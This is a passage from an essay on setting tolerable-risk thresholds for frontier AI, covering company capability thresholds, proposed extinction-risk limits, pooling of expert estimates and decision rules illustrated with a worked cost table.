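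AI companies usually rely instead on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains. These are easier to test for than a probability of disaster, but they don't specify how much risk a company accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 4% on how well it sets its risk tolerance, partly because the company promises to avoid "severe harm" without defining it. The recommended remedy is to publish the maximum risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity.

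The numbers people have suggested are very far apart. In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says humanity would accept an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". Abaluck leaves the threshold for a shutdown open but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. That is ten million times Russell's figure, although Abaluck means it as a clear case for action, not as the limit of what is tolerable.

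On Russell's standard, the acceptable risk for the rest of the century is less than one in a million. If the panel's credences were for extinction, even the expert at 0.1% would put the risk at more than a thousand times the limit, and the choice of pooling rule would make no difference. But Russell's figure doesn't account for the cost of reducing the risk, so it is not an action threshold in the sense of c/(rL) and can't be used to work out which precautions are worth buying.

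A limit also needs a rule for what to count. Companies increasingly measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, ten successive models could each add 0.1 percentage points, stay under a limit of 0.5 points, and together raise the total risk by 1 point. Abaluck suggests that regulators might combine several kinds of risk by taking the largest. Five separate dangers of 5% each would then count as 5%, although the chance of at least one of them could be as high as 25%.

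Who sets the limit matters as much as what the limit is. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit where participants agreed that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", and some warned that putting a number on them can hide this. Participants wanted governments, companies, researchers and the public all to take part. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that many groups deliberate to set limits, and that the limits include a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain. In a survey cited in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, AI experts rated such limits among the best measures for reducing large-scale risks, but some thought they might work only if legitimate outsiders set them.

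The most serious problem with this division of labour is that the experts' part isn't purely factual. If the public chooses a threshold of 10%, whoever chooses between the panel's mean and its geometric pool decides the policy. The public could reduce this danger by requiring the experts to choose their pooling rule before anyone knows the threshold. Even then, the group's probabilities and values would be formed separately, which by Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem can lead to an outcome that everybody opposes. And if published estimates are too unreliable to justify restricting people, choosing the threshold democratically doesn't make them more reliable.

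Some people at the summit objected that AI systems are too new and too general for anyone to estimate their risks as precisely as an aircraft's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start early, but nuclear engineers could test components and count their failures, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

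### Choosing measures that suit every estimate

Instead of choosing a single probability, a government could look for measures that do well across the whole range of credences, from 0.1% to 60%. Suppose a cheaper alternative to the original precaution costs 0.002 and removes 5% of the risk instead of 20%. The table gives each option's expected loss plus its cost, so lower numbers are better.

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 5% | If it is 17.2% | If it is 60% |
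|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0500 | 2.50 | 8.60 | 30.0 |
| Cheap measure | 0.0495 | 2.38 | 8.17 | 28.5 |
| Original precaution | 1.04 | 3.00 | 7.88 | 25.0 |

The cheap measure is better than doing nothing by each of the five experts' estimates, so they can all support it without settling their disagreement. It also raises the risk needed to justify the original precaution from 10% to 13.3%, because the precaution must now be better than the cheap measure as well as better than doing nothing.

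Elkin and Pettigrew describe two rules for making such choices. *Maximality* excludes an option if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It excludes doing nothing but can't choose between the two measures. *Gamma-maximin* compares the options at their worst and picks the one whose worst case is least bad. All three options are at their worst when the risk is 60%, so the rule picks the original precaution. It would make the same choice if four of the experts said 0.1% and only one said 60%, which gives the most worried member control over the decision. (Both rules respect unanimous preferences when people have the same values, but neither always does when their values differ.)

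A less extreme approach is to narrow the range. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a range of probabilities consisting only of weighted averages of its members' probabilities. If we also gave every expert on the panel a weight of at least 10%, the range would shrink to between 8.7% and 38.6%. No single expert could then set the group's probability alone, but someone would have to justify the 10% minimum, and the range would still include the 13.3% threshold.

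Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a version of this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, without trying to put probabilities on AI's future. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty and build *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses ways to improve resilience without exceptional powers, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

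Measures acceptable to everyone may be far too weak. If the risk is 60%, the cheap measure reduces an expected loss of 30 by only 1.5. A measure is also acceptable across the whole range of estimates only if everyone thinks it helps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase the danger, while others expect the same restrictions to save us, so considering the full range of p won't produce a policy that suits both.

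Reducing uncertainty is easier to agree on, and we can estimate what it is worth. Suppose the five experts have five rival theories, each equally likely to be true. Buying the original precaution now, with no cheaper alternative available, has an expected net benefit of 0.72. If the government could first find out which theory was true, it would buy only if the risk was 20% or 60%, raising the expected net benefit to 1.2. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.48, almost half the price of the precaution, for research that would identify the true theory in time to act on it.
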